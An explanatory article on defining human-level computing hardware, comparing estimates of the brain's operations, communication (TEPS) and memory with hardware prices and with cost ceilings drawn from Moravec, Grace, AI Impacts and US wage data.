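# Human-level computing hardware: defining it by brain-equivalent operations and cost

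## What human-level hardware means

Human-level hardware is computing hardware that performs as many operations per second as a human brain, at no more than the cost of a human. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), gave the term this meaning in 2017 and last revised its account in 2020. *Human-level hardware timeline* (AI Impacts, 2017) words the cost limit slightly differently, as "at no greater cost than that of running a human brain". AI Impacts means what a person earns, which it puts at very roughly $100 an hour, rather than the literal cost of running a brain, which is little more than the cost of a person's food.

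AI Impacts wants to know when hardware reaches this level because human-level hardware running human-level software would give human-level AI at human cost. It calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the human brain does to produce any behaviour a human can. On the simplest picture, useful behaviour per dollar is the number of operations a dollar buys multiplied by the useful behaviour the software gets from each operation. Software a tenth as efficient as the brain could then still give human-level AI if it ran on hardware ten times better than the threshold. AI Impacts accepts that a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in the other, and so calls the implications of human-level hardware alone "not straightforward".

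People use "human-level AI" both for a machine that can do what a human does at any cost and speed, and for a machine cheap enough to replace a human. AI Impacts includes cost in its definition of human-level hardware, so the term refers to hardware for the second kind of machine. AI Impacts (2014) separates the two kinds because they bear on different questions. Price hardly matters to how people would react to such a machine, or to whether it would acquire resources illicitly. It is decisive for the labour market and economic growth, because no employer would replace a person with an AI that did the same work for ten billion dollars a year, or over a million dollars an hour. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, warned that people often imagine the two kinds arriving together, although the expensive kind could plausibly come years earlier.

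### Operations, speed and price

An operation is any step from inputs to an output that an analyst treats as basic and does not break down further. The choice of step is a convention, and today it is usually the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation (such as 6.2 × 10⁴ for 62,000). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that a FLOP itself breaks down into a series of much simpler logical steps. He wrote the study, which remains a standard reference on the question, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts.

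FLOP/s, which AI Impacts writes as FLOPS, is the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per second. It relates to a FLOP count as speed relates to distance. ResNet-152, a program that classifies photographs, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image, according to a figure Carlsmith cites. NVIDIA's V100, a chip for parallel arithmetic, can reach about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that speed it would process about ten thousand images per second, though real programs seldom keep a chip at its top speed.

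Older writing uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a computer's program. It is not equivalent to a FLOP because, besides arithmetic, it may fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. To convert this to FLOP/s, Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, used an empirical rule from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*: millions of FLOP/s equal 2.3 times MIPS raised to the power 0.89. The rule gives 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about a third of the instruction count. Grace did not think this difference mattered much. She estimated that hardware was improving tenfold per dollar about every four years, so a factor of three shifts a forecast by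 roughly two years, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Carlsmith gives 2020 figures for a V100 chip and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The V100 cost about $10,000, which works out at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion, or 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar. Fugaku was four thousand times faster than the chip but delivered 25 times fewer FLOP/s per dollar. This somewhat overstates the chip's advantage, since its price leaves out the computer around it and Fugaku's includes development costs. If the threshold for human-level hardware includes cost, the cheap chip matters more than the supercomputer, whereas a threshold without cost would depend only on the speed of the largest machine in existence.

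Authors express price-performance in several ways. Moravec plotted MIPS per $1,000. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil also used the $1,000 computer as his benchmark, and wrote in Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine* that it took 90 years to get the first one capable of 1 MIPS. That is a thousand instructions per second per dollar, about ten million times worse than the V100 if one instruction counts as one FLOP. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* uses the inverse, dollars per FLOPS, and gives a figure of about three billionths of a dollar for 2015.

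FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic. The computer also has to store numbers and move them to its arithmetic units, which sit idle if either step is too slow. Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and communication, and he warned that readers therefore can't tell directly from his figures which actual computers would match a brain. The same warning applies to any threshold in FLOP/s, including this one.

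### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain has no specified processing speed, so researchers have to estimate its operations per second from its parts or its abilities. Estimates based on its parts depend mostly on neurons, synapses and spikes.

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and a human brain has around 100 billion (10¹¹) of them. A typical neuron receives signals on a tree of short branches and sends its own along one long fibre. The fibre divides at its far end, and the points where its tips meet other neurons are called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

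The signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that a neuron produces when the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a certain level. The spike travels down the fibre to the synapses, where it can trigger a release of chemicals. These cross the narrow gap and change the voltage of the receiving neuron, making it more or less likely to spike. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists consider these changes one of the main mechanisms of learning.

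One way to estimate the brain's computation in FLOP/s is to multiply the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by the FLOPs needed to process each arrival. In the simplest models, an arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes about one FLOP. Estimates differ on whether one FLOP per arrival is close to enough, and on how much to add for learning and for the brain's other kinds of signal.

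AI Impacts' definition requires "some natural interpretation of the brain as performing computations", but it is not obvious that a single interpretation stands out. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing example is made of steel. One can ask how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, but asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to is much murkier. Carlsmith thinks the idea of the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s has the same problem. He instead estimates how many operations would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not anything in the brain resembles a FLOP. Such an estimate can replace the brain's own speed in the definition. If it is correct, hardware that reaches it has enough operations for those tasks, but hardware that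 falls short might too, since a cleverer design could need fewer.

### The test

The definition leaves the brain estimate, the cost ceiling and the hardware unspecified. The brain estimate, B, is the number of operations per second attributed to a human brain. The cost ceiling, W, is the most that an hour of brain-equivalent hardware may cost. The hardware is described by its price-performance, p, in operations per second per dollar, and its working life, L, in hours.

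Dividing B by p gives the purchase price of enough hardware to match the brain. Dividing that price by L spreads it over the hours in which the hardware works. The hardware is human-level if the resulting hourly cost is no higher than the ceiling:

B / (p × L) ≤ W

If B is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, then at the V100's p of 10¹⁰ the purchase price is 10¹⁵ / 10¹⁰, or $100,000, for ten chips. Three years of running day and night is about 26,000 hours, so the chips cost about $3.80 an hour. The hardware of 2020 therefore meets the ceiling of $100 an hour, at about 1/26 of that cost.

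That margin depends on the brain estimate. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible from the brain's mechanisms, the same chips would cost $380 an hour and fail the test. They pass only if the estimate is below about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and published estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, according to AI Impacts (2015). In 2015, Grace applied the test to several well-known brain estimates, using the same hardware price for each, and got hourly costs from $3 to $1 trillion.

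The hardware's assumed working life matters much less. AI Impacts assumed five years in its 2015 prices and three in 2017, which changes the hourly cost by a factor of 1.7. Idle time has a larger effect. If the ten V100s ran only 40 hours a week, they would run for about 6,200 hours over three years and cost $16 an hour instead of $3.80. Most calculations assume that computers run all the time, since they do not need to sleep.

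The formula counts only the purchase price, but its left-hand side should also include electricity, cooling and repairs. An analyst can either add these costs or use a rental price, which should already cover them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on running detailed simulations of human brains, uses an hourly price. It estimates that simulating one brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips (a later NVIDIA model) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at $2 per chip-hour. The simulation would run at up to about five times the speed of a living brain, so an hour of simulated thought might cost as little as $4,000 to $16,000, which is at least 40 times a $100 ceiling.

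Rearranged, the test requires hardware with p of at least B / (W × L). AI Impacts used this form in 2017. At $100 an hour, three years of a human's time cost $2.6 million, so the hardware may cost up to that much to buy. AI Impacts estimated the brain at 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, which it inferred from how much the brain communicates. Human-level hardware must therefore deliver at least 0.4 × 10¹⁰ to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar, depending on where the brain falls in that range. The V100 of 2020, at 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar, is good enough if the brain is at the low end but falls short by a factor of 13 if it is at the high end.

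Researchers were proposing speeds and costs for human-level hardware long before AI Impacts named the threshold. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in 1974 he was thinking of a trillion operations per second from a project costing a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s, he wanted a hundred times that speed from a $1,000 computer. Kurzweil looked for the year when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives that year as about 2023. Sandberg and Bostrom asked when a $1 million project could simulate a brain.

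The formula does not include software. By the round numbers above, ten V100s were human-level hardware in 2020, but no one had a program that would make them do a person's work. Carlsmith attaches the condition "given the right software" to his estimate and adds that such software may be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil also knew that software was needed, and each gave separate arguments for expecting it to come. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held in the 1970s that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. By contrast, Moravec's first estimate was that the brain was a million times faster than the machines AI researchers were then using.

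## Counting communication and memory instead of arithmetic

Estimating the brain's computing power in FLOP/s requires a judgement about how much arithmetic to count for each spike. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) avoids this judgement by using traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a computer can follow each second. In the brain, the links are synapses, and following a link means passing a spike across it. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, and counting them is easier than deciding how many operations each one triggers.

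AI Impacts also suspected that moving data limits brains and large computers more than arithmetic does. If engineers double a computer's processors, they must more than double the connections to keep all the processors exchanging data quickly, so communication takes a growing share of the cost as machines get bigger. As evidence from the brain, AI Impacts estimated from published figures on energy use that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to communication, and it had the impression that the fibres carrying spikes make up a substantial part of the brain's mass. The brain presumably would not have evolved to use those resources for communication if they had been more useful elsewhere. But the same reasoning applies to whatever uses the rest of the energy, so it gives only weak support to the idea that communication is the bottleneck. AI Impacts also accepted that a computer with a different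 design might have a different bottleneck from the brain.

The suspicion about computers has held up better. AI Impacts thought in 2015 that communication could become a very large bottleneck as neural networks grew. NVIDIA now describes this happening in the training of mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them on any given piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, a language model of this kind, has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only about 37 billion of them on each word or part of a word. This saves arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, which must exchange data and results at every layer of experts, so eventually adding chips no longer speeds up training. NVIDIA has an interest in stressing this problem because it sells the links between chips, though the extra traffic does follow from how these models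 work.

AI Impacts also preferred TEPS because it expected special chip designs to improve communication much less than arithmetic, though it had not investigated this. Chips designed for one kind of arithmetic can do it far faster than a general-purpose computer, so they would make a forecast based on general-purpose prices too late.

### The benchmark and the brain's score

Supercomputer operators measure TEPS with a benchmark called Graph500. A graph in this sense is a set of points, or nodes, with links between them, or edges. The benchmark has five steps:

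1. The computer generates a list of random edges.
2. It builds a graph from the list. The benchmark times this step separately.
3. It picks 64 starting nodes at random, each with at least one edge to another node.
4. From each starting node it makes a breadth-first search: it visits all the neighbours, then all of their unvisited neighbours, and so on outwards. For every node it records the "parent" from which the search arrived. The time for this step determines the TEPS score.
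5. It checks that the recorded parents form a correct search tree, and outputs the results.

Traversing a random graph takes very little arithmetic. A node's neighbours can be anywhere in memory or on another machine, so the computer spends most of its time fetching data and passing messages.

A brain cannot run Graph500, but it is already a network, so AI Impacts counted how many of its edges carry a signal each second:

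synapses × average spikes per second at each synapse = TEPS

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The top of this range is about 36 times the bottom, mostly because the firing rate varies by a factor of 20, while the number of synapses varies by a factor of less than two. AI Impacts wanted to use how often synapses carry spikes, but Grace (2015) explains in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that this was too hard to find out, so the calculation uses how often neurons fire. The two averages are equal only if fast-firing neurons have about as many synapses as slow ones. If fast-firing neurons have more, the brain's score should be higher.

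The comparison also treats a spike as equivalent to one traversed edge. A spike might carry more information, because its exact timing can matter. One of the people behind the AI Impacts page expected this to make a difference of less than a factor of two, because information grows only logarithmically with the precision of timing. Doubling the number of possible firing times adds just one bit to each message. The comparison also leaves out signals inside a neuron, so the figure may be too low for that reason too.

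Benchmark graphs also have fewer connections per node than the brain, with an average of 32 edges per node compared with 3,600 to 6,400 synapses per neuron, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. AI Impacts did not expect this difference to matter much, because the time a breadth-first search takes depends on the total number of edges and hardly on how they are distributed among nodes. For example, replacing ten linked nodes of ten edges each with a single node of about ninety edges leaves the computer's work nearly the same. The brain's connections may also be more local than those of a random graph, which would make them easier to follow.

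The total number of edges is a bigger concern. The largest benchmark graphs in 2015 had 2 × 10¹² nodes, about twenty times as many as the brain has neurons. With 32 edges per node, and each edge shared by two nodes, such a graph has only about 3.5 × 10¹³ edges, between a fifth and a ninth as many as the brain has synapses. A computer could therefore match the brain's TEPS on the benchmark without having room for a network as large as the brain's.

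### What brain-level communication costs

In 2015, hardware capable of a billion TEPS cost about $11,000, or $0.26 an hour including energy, with the purchase price spread over five years. AI Impacts therefore estimated that hardware with the brain's communication capacity would cost $200 million to $7 billion, or $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The fastest machine at the time, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scored 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the low end of the estimated range for the brain.

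AI Impacts then guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years. The low end of the cost range was 47 times the $100 ceiling and the high end was 1,700 times, so at that rate the cost would fall to the ceiling in 7 to 13 years. (Grace's summary and one line of the original page round this to 7 to 14.) Human-level communication would then have arrived between about 2022 and 2029. Grace noted that this was later than forecasts based on arithmetic. Moravec's brain estimate implied that human-level hardware had already arrived by 2015, and Kurzweil's implied that it was about four years away.

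The forecast can be checked against a record from November 2025. NVIDIA ran the benchmark on 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave, and scored 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The graph had 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion edges, so one search took less than a tenth of a second. The run displaced Fugaku, which had led 11 consecutive lists with about 2 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, according to *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking*, an announcement from RIKEN, the Japanese institute that operates it. As of June 2026, the November 2025 list was the latest on Graph500's website.

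At a rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, the cluster costs about $22,000 an hour, or 5.5 cents an hour per billion TEPS. At that price, matching the brain's range would cost roughly $1,000 to $35,000 an hour. Communication has become about five times cheaper since 2015, while AI Impacts' growth rate would have made it several hundred times cheaper. At that rate, the low end of the range should have fallen below the ceiling in about 2022, but it is still ten times the ceiling.

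Part of this shortfall comes from comparing different kinds of price. The 2015 figure covers purchase and energy, whereas a rental price also includes the owner's other costs and profit. This difference might account for a factor of about two, but hardly a factor of a hundred. The use of a record-breaking machine for the newer figure doesn't explain the shortfall either, since Sequoia cost roughly $250 million, or about $10,500 per billion TEPS, which is very close to the general price that AI Impacts used.

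The growth rate was weakly supported from the start. AI Impacts inferred it from the price of FLOP/s, assuming the two would improve together, and Grace called it a "fairly wild guess".

Still, brain-level communication may be available for less than the record run suggests. The H100 is built mainly for arithmetic, so anyone who rents it for a graph search pays for circuits that the search barely uses. The score also depends heavily on the program and the network between the chips. An earlier Graph500 list includes two other H100 clusters: Eos, which belongs to NVIDIA, and a smaller one at the same Dallas site. With eight chips per machine and the same rental price, the three compare as follows:

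| Cluster | H100 chips | Trillion TEPS | Billion TEPS per chip | Cost of the brain's range, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eos | 3,328 | 39 | 12 | $4,200–$150,000 |
| Dallas, earlier run | 4,096 | 127 | 31 | $1,600–$57,000 |
| Dallas, record run | 8,192 | 410 | 50 | $1,000–$35,000 |

Brain-level communication costs about as much as it did in 2015 if we use Eos's score, and a quarter of that if we use the score from the record run, which used the same chip. NVIDIA credits the record partly to new software that lets the chips exchange data directly, without going through each machine's main processor. More gains of this kind could follow.

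TEPS cost much less on small graphs. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks machines by TEPS per watt, and its leader for small data is a single computer in Changsha that scored 1.8 × 10¹² TEPS while drawing 83 watts. That equals the output of 37 H100s in the record run. Ten such computers would match the low end of the brain's range, and they would meet the $100 ceiling if each cost less than about $270,000 and ran for three years. A price below that seems likely for a machine with 64 processor cores.

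However, the graph in that test had only 67 million nodes, over a thousand times fewer than the brain has neurons. A graph that size fits in one computer, so no messages have to cross a network. A model of the whole brain would have to be spread over many machines, and its cost would depend on how much of the brain's traffic stays local. So the small-graph price is probably too low for a whole brain, and the record run's price may be too high.

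AI may not need this kind of communication. AI Impacts interprets the brain's TEPS as a minimum for a computer that simulates the brain's connections and firing. A program that did the same tasks differently could use fewer messages, or more regular ones. NVIDIA contrasts the scattered, unpredictable data of graphs with the dense, orderly data of language models, which computers can move in large blocks. A high price per TEPS is therefore better evidence about the cost of brain simulation than about the cost of AI in general.

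### Turning TEPS back into FLOP/s

AI Impacts also converted the TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s. Among the few computers it compared, TEPS and FLOP/s rose roughly in proportion, at about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, its 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS correspond to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at the low end and between 3 and 4 × 10¹⁷ at the high end. AI Impacts took the range for its 2017 threshold from this estimate.

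The ratio amounts to about 600 FLOP for every spike that arrives at a synapse, compared with about one in the simplest models. AI Impacts based the figure of 600 on how much arithmetic the computers in its sample could do in the time they took to follow one edge, not on anything it knew about synapses.

That amount depends on the computer, especially on the format it uses for numbers. Scientific programs usually need 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. AI programs can manage with 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to about three digits, and NVIDIA's chips have many more circuits for these. The supercomputer ranking TOP500 lists Eos at a peak of 189 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, or about 57 trillion FLOP/s for each of its H100 chips. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s.

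The record run's 50 billion TEPS per chip works out to 0.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s when arithmetic speed is measured with 64-bit numbers, but only 0.05 billion with 16-bit numbers. By AI Impacts' method, the first ratio puts the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the second at 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Software also changes the ratio, which is 0.2 billion on Eos with the same chip and 64-bit numbers. Because these differences have nothing to do with the brain, the converted figure is best read as the arithmetic speed a particular machine has when its communication matches the brain's. It is a poor estimate of how much arithmetic the brain's tasks require.

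The 16-bit circuits have improved arithmetic far more than communication, as AI Impacts expected of special-purpose chips. As a result, the same hardware can now meet an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s but fall short of its TEPS. One H100, at $2.74 an hour, has the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, but matching the brain's TEPS at the record run's rate takes between 360 and 12,800 H100s.

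### Memory

Hardware must also hold whatever the brain stores. AI Impacts put this at 10 to 100 terabytes, or between a quarter of a bit and four and a half bits per synapse. Moravec's 1998 estimate was 100 terabytes, the top of that range. He observed that computers tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a brain of 100 million MIPS should have 100 million megabytes. Allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses gives the same answer.

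Slow storage such as hard disks cost about $30 a terabyte in 2015, so this much memory cost $300 to $3,000, or less than ten cents an hour over five years. On that basis, memory is a trivial part of the cost of human-level hardware.

But slow storage would be useless for running anything like a brain. At the firing rates above, an average synapse carries a spike between once every ten seconds and twice a second, and a simulation has to look up the synapse's strength each time. A hard disk that reads 200 megabytes a second takes about 14 hours to read 10 terabytes once.

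The data would have to sit in fast memory close to the processors, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of it. Holding 10 to 100 terabytes would take 125 to 1,250 chips, at a total of about $340 to $3,400 an hour. This overstates the cost of the memory itself, because the price also covers the chips' processors, and a designer could combine fewer processors with more memory. But with the chips that AI companies rent, a machine that meets the arithmetic threshold of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has less than 1% of the fast memory it would need on AI Impacts' lowest figure. By Moravec's rule of thumb, counting one FLOP as one instruction, an H100 should have 1,000 terabytes of memory.

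### Ten bits a second

People discussing the brain's speed sometimes cite a much smaller number, about 10 bits per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, calculated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour conveys information at this rate. A fast typist, for instance, hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable.

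This figure cannot serve as a threshold for hardware because it measures how much information comes out in behaviour, and any pocket calculator can put out more than 10 bits a second. Choosing those bits can take almost any amount of computation. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys five bits by picking one, whether the choice took a glance or an hour's thought.

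## Setting the cost that a machine must match

An estimate of the brain's arithmetic, communication or memory gives the capacity a machine needs, but not how many such machines anyone can afford. A single one with suitable software would show that human-level AI is possible, whatever it cost. But once such machines cost less than people, a company can run thousands of copies, employers can consider them as an alternative to staff, and hundreds of research groups can test their ideas on hardware with enough capacity. The cost ceiling is meant to mark that point, and proposed ceilings range from $1,000 for a whole machine to $100 per hour of use.

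### Moravec's case for a cheap machine

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's brain estimate. Moravec expected their successors to pass the estimate within about ten years, but he did not think anyone would use them for AI. He saw no reason to occupy a scarce $20 million machine with imitating one person when millions of real people were available for much less, and scientists needed those machines for simulations they could run no other way. An artificial human would make economic sense only once it cost less than a real one, and Moravec put that point at a "brain" costing about $1,000.

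This is right about labour costs. A $20 million machine that runs day and night for three years costs about $760 an hour, many times what employers pay for most people. But David Villa, a reader whose comments appear with the essay, thought a first machine could be worth the money for other reasons. It would prove that machine intelligence is possible, which some serious thinkers doubted, and governments spend far more than $20 million to test a theory in particle physics. And if a $20 million machine came close to human level, one for $30 or $40 million might go beyond it and could help to produce cheaper and better machines. Moravec replied that the true price would be at least hundreds of millions, because the machine would also need upkeep, and that too few people expected AI to repay such a sum. He also preferred to wait because computing power per dollar was growing exponentially, whereas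 a bigger budget raises computing power only in proportion to the money.

Companies have since spent sums of this size. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Moravec's argument assumes a buyer who wants the labour of one imitation human. It does not apply to these companies because they train a model once and run many copies of it, so many users share the cost. Moravec described a similar arrangement elsewhere in his essay, in which factory supercomputers do the learning and each robot receives a copy of the result on a computer with perhaps a thousandth of the power. A ceiling based on one person's cost therefore suits the computer that runs a copy but is far too low for the computer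 that trains the original.

### Cheap machines and the pace of research

Moravec also cared about price because he believed that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990, by his account, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS throughout. Laboratories had used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones, moving from computers that cost a few million dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 machines in the early 1980s, $10,000 workstations a few years later and $1,000 home computers in 1990. After that there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the speed available to AI programs began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that read text, recognised speech and drove vehicles across the country started to work.

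On this view, a supercomputer in a weapons laboratory doesn't help a robotics researcher who cannot use it. Moravec had also gained little from an expensive machine that he could use. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried to run his robot program on a CM-2, which had 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS and was much easier to use.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that if progress depends on the speed of each researcher's computer, a funder should fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He also suspected a selection effect. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision and speech, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed. In the fields they chose, progress might depend on how much knowledge a program contained.

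Moravec answered the point about funding with a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer with full support. The computer starts at 100 MIPS, its speed at that price doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with one computer each would cost $200 million a year, and their computers would reach the required speed in year 20, since a millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. If the funder kept only ten researchers and gave each a machine costing $10 million a year, the machines would reach that speed in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, and he thought few applications would justify an AI costing $10 million a year.

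Hanson replied that the model did not specify how many trials were needed or how quickly a given number of researchers could run them. He noted that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop work at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody has estimated those numbers convincingly, so Moravec's claim gives a reason to prefer a low ceiling on cost but no way to calculate one.

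### The $1,000, $1 million and $100-an-hour ceilings

Moravec lowered his own cost ceiling for a human-level machine over several decades. He recalls that by the end of the 1970s he had given up on a project costing billions and hoped for a supercomputer like those in weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s that seemed unlikely too, and he was thinking of a $10,000 machine. He cut this to $1,000 in the 1990s, when he found that computing was getting cheaper faster than before. Between 1974 and 1998, his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold while his cost ceiling fell by a factor of a few million, so the ceiling accounts for most of the change in the price-performance he required.

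Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Grace chose $1 million, as the price by which she expected someone to build a human-level AI at the latest. She reasoned that a computer should be worth about that much if it lasts three years and replaces a person who earns around $50 an hour. In general:

highest purchase price = hourly ceiling × hours of work over the machine's life

Grace's figure implies 20,000 hours of work, or about 128 hours a week for three years. At 40 hours a week, the same machine would be worth only about $310,000. AI Impacts likewise reaches $2.6 million by assuming that the machine earns $100 every hour for three years.

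The table spreads several purchase prices over three years. The last column is based on hardware becoming ten times cheaper every four years, the rate AI Impacts used in 2015.

| Purchase price | Hourly cost, running all the time | Hourly cost, 40 hours a week | Years before hardware reaches $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Moravec, 1998) | $0.04 | $0.16 | 0 |
| $10,000 (Moravec, mid-1980s) | $0.38 | $1.60 | 4 |
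| $1 million (Grace; Sandberg and Bostrom) | $38 | $160 | 12 |
| $2.6 million (AI Impacts) | $100 | $420 | 14 |
| $20 million (the supercomputer Moravec ruled out) | $760 | $3,200 | 17 |

Grace argued that Moravec's $1,000 ceiling was too low. A brain that costs $0.16 an hour could earn at least several hundred times as much, so employers would start buying well before the price fell to $1,000. Even a $100,000 machine working 40 hours a week would cost only $16 an hour, far less than a person paid $50 an hour. Grace acknowledged that doing a job involves costs besides the brain, but did not think there were many.

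Moravec was thinking of robots, which also need bodies, and this may explain part of the gap. But $1,000 would be the right limit for the brain only if the body used up nearly all of the robot's earnings. His reply to Hanson also suggests that he did not hold to the limit very strictly. The $100,000-a-year computer in that model costs $48 an hour for a 40-hour week, close to Grace's $50.

A thousandfold difference in the ceiling is three factors of ten, so it shifts the date by 12 years at the rate in the table. Grace found that her 2015 hardware prices roughly agreed with Moravec's chart, so her earlier date for the same brain estimate came from the ceiling. The same thousandfold difference would shift the date by 30 to 48 years if prices fell tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, as AI Impacts thought they were doing by 2017.

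### Electricity, food and wages

Taken literally, "the cost of running a human brain" is far less than a wage. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour in electricity. *The Economics of Intelligence* calculates that the brain uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about six cents at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, or a quarter of a cent an hour.

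Food is a more expensive source of energy. If a person eats $12 worth a day, feeding the whole body costs 50 cents an hour, and the brain's share is 10 cents because it uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Employing the person costs an average of about $50 an hour in the United States. The least and most expensive meanings of the phrase therefore differ by a factor of about 19,000. Even if prices fell tenfold every four years, switching from one meaning to the other would move a forecast by 17 years.

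The cost of the electricity a brain would use is a poor ceiling for the total cost of hardware. Renting an H100 costs about a thousand times as much, but the rent also covers the chip and its building, whereas the electricity figure leaves out the cost of raising and educating the person. Fattorini and colleagues estimate that energy makes up only 2–6% of the cost of developing frontier models. A machine that used as little power as the brain could therefore still be far too expensive to compete with a worker. The brain's 20 watts are more useful for comparing with a machine's power use, for instance to work out how many artificial brains a power station could supply.

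### Whose wage, and for how many hours

Average pay in the United States is well below AI Impacts' $100 an hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), a civilian worker cost an employer an average of $49.46 per hour worked in June 2026. Wages and salaries made up $33.85 of this, and the rest went on benefits such as paid leave, health insurance and contributions to Social Security. The total is a better ceiling for the machine's hourly cost than wages alone, because an employer who replaces a person with a machine saves the benefits too.

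The average hides a wide spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) gives these costs for March:

| Worker | Employer's cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile of wages | $18.90 |
| Service occupations, average | $27.06 |
| Median wage | $37.01 |
| Registered nurses, average | $77.32 |
| Management, business and finance, average | $88.30 |
| 90th percentile of wages | $94.96 |

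$100 an hour is roughly the cost of a highly paid American professional. Grace used it that way in 2015, when she estimated how soon AI might compete with "a $100/hour human". AI Impacts later applied the figure to humans in general. Replacing it with the US average halves the maximum purchase price of the hardware, to $1.3 million. Hardware would then become cheap enough a little over a year later if prices fall tenfold every four years, and three to five years later at the slower rates.

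The choice of worker matters more when hardware is close to the threshold. Matching Kurzweil's brain estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second, counting each as one FLOP, would take ten H100s running at peak speed and cost $27.40 an hour. That is about a third of the cost of a nurse but slightly more than that of an average service worker, so the hardware would be human-level for nursing but not for service work. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), in its current version, quotes a stricter definition from surveys of AI experts, in which machines must do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Under that definition, the hardware must cost less than the cheapest human labour.

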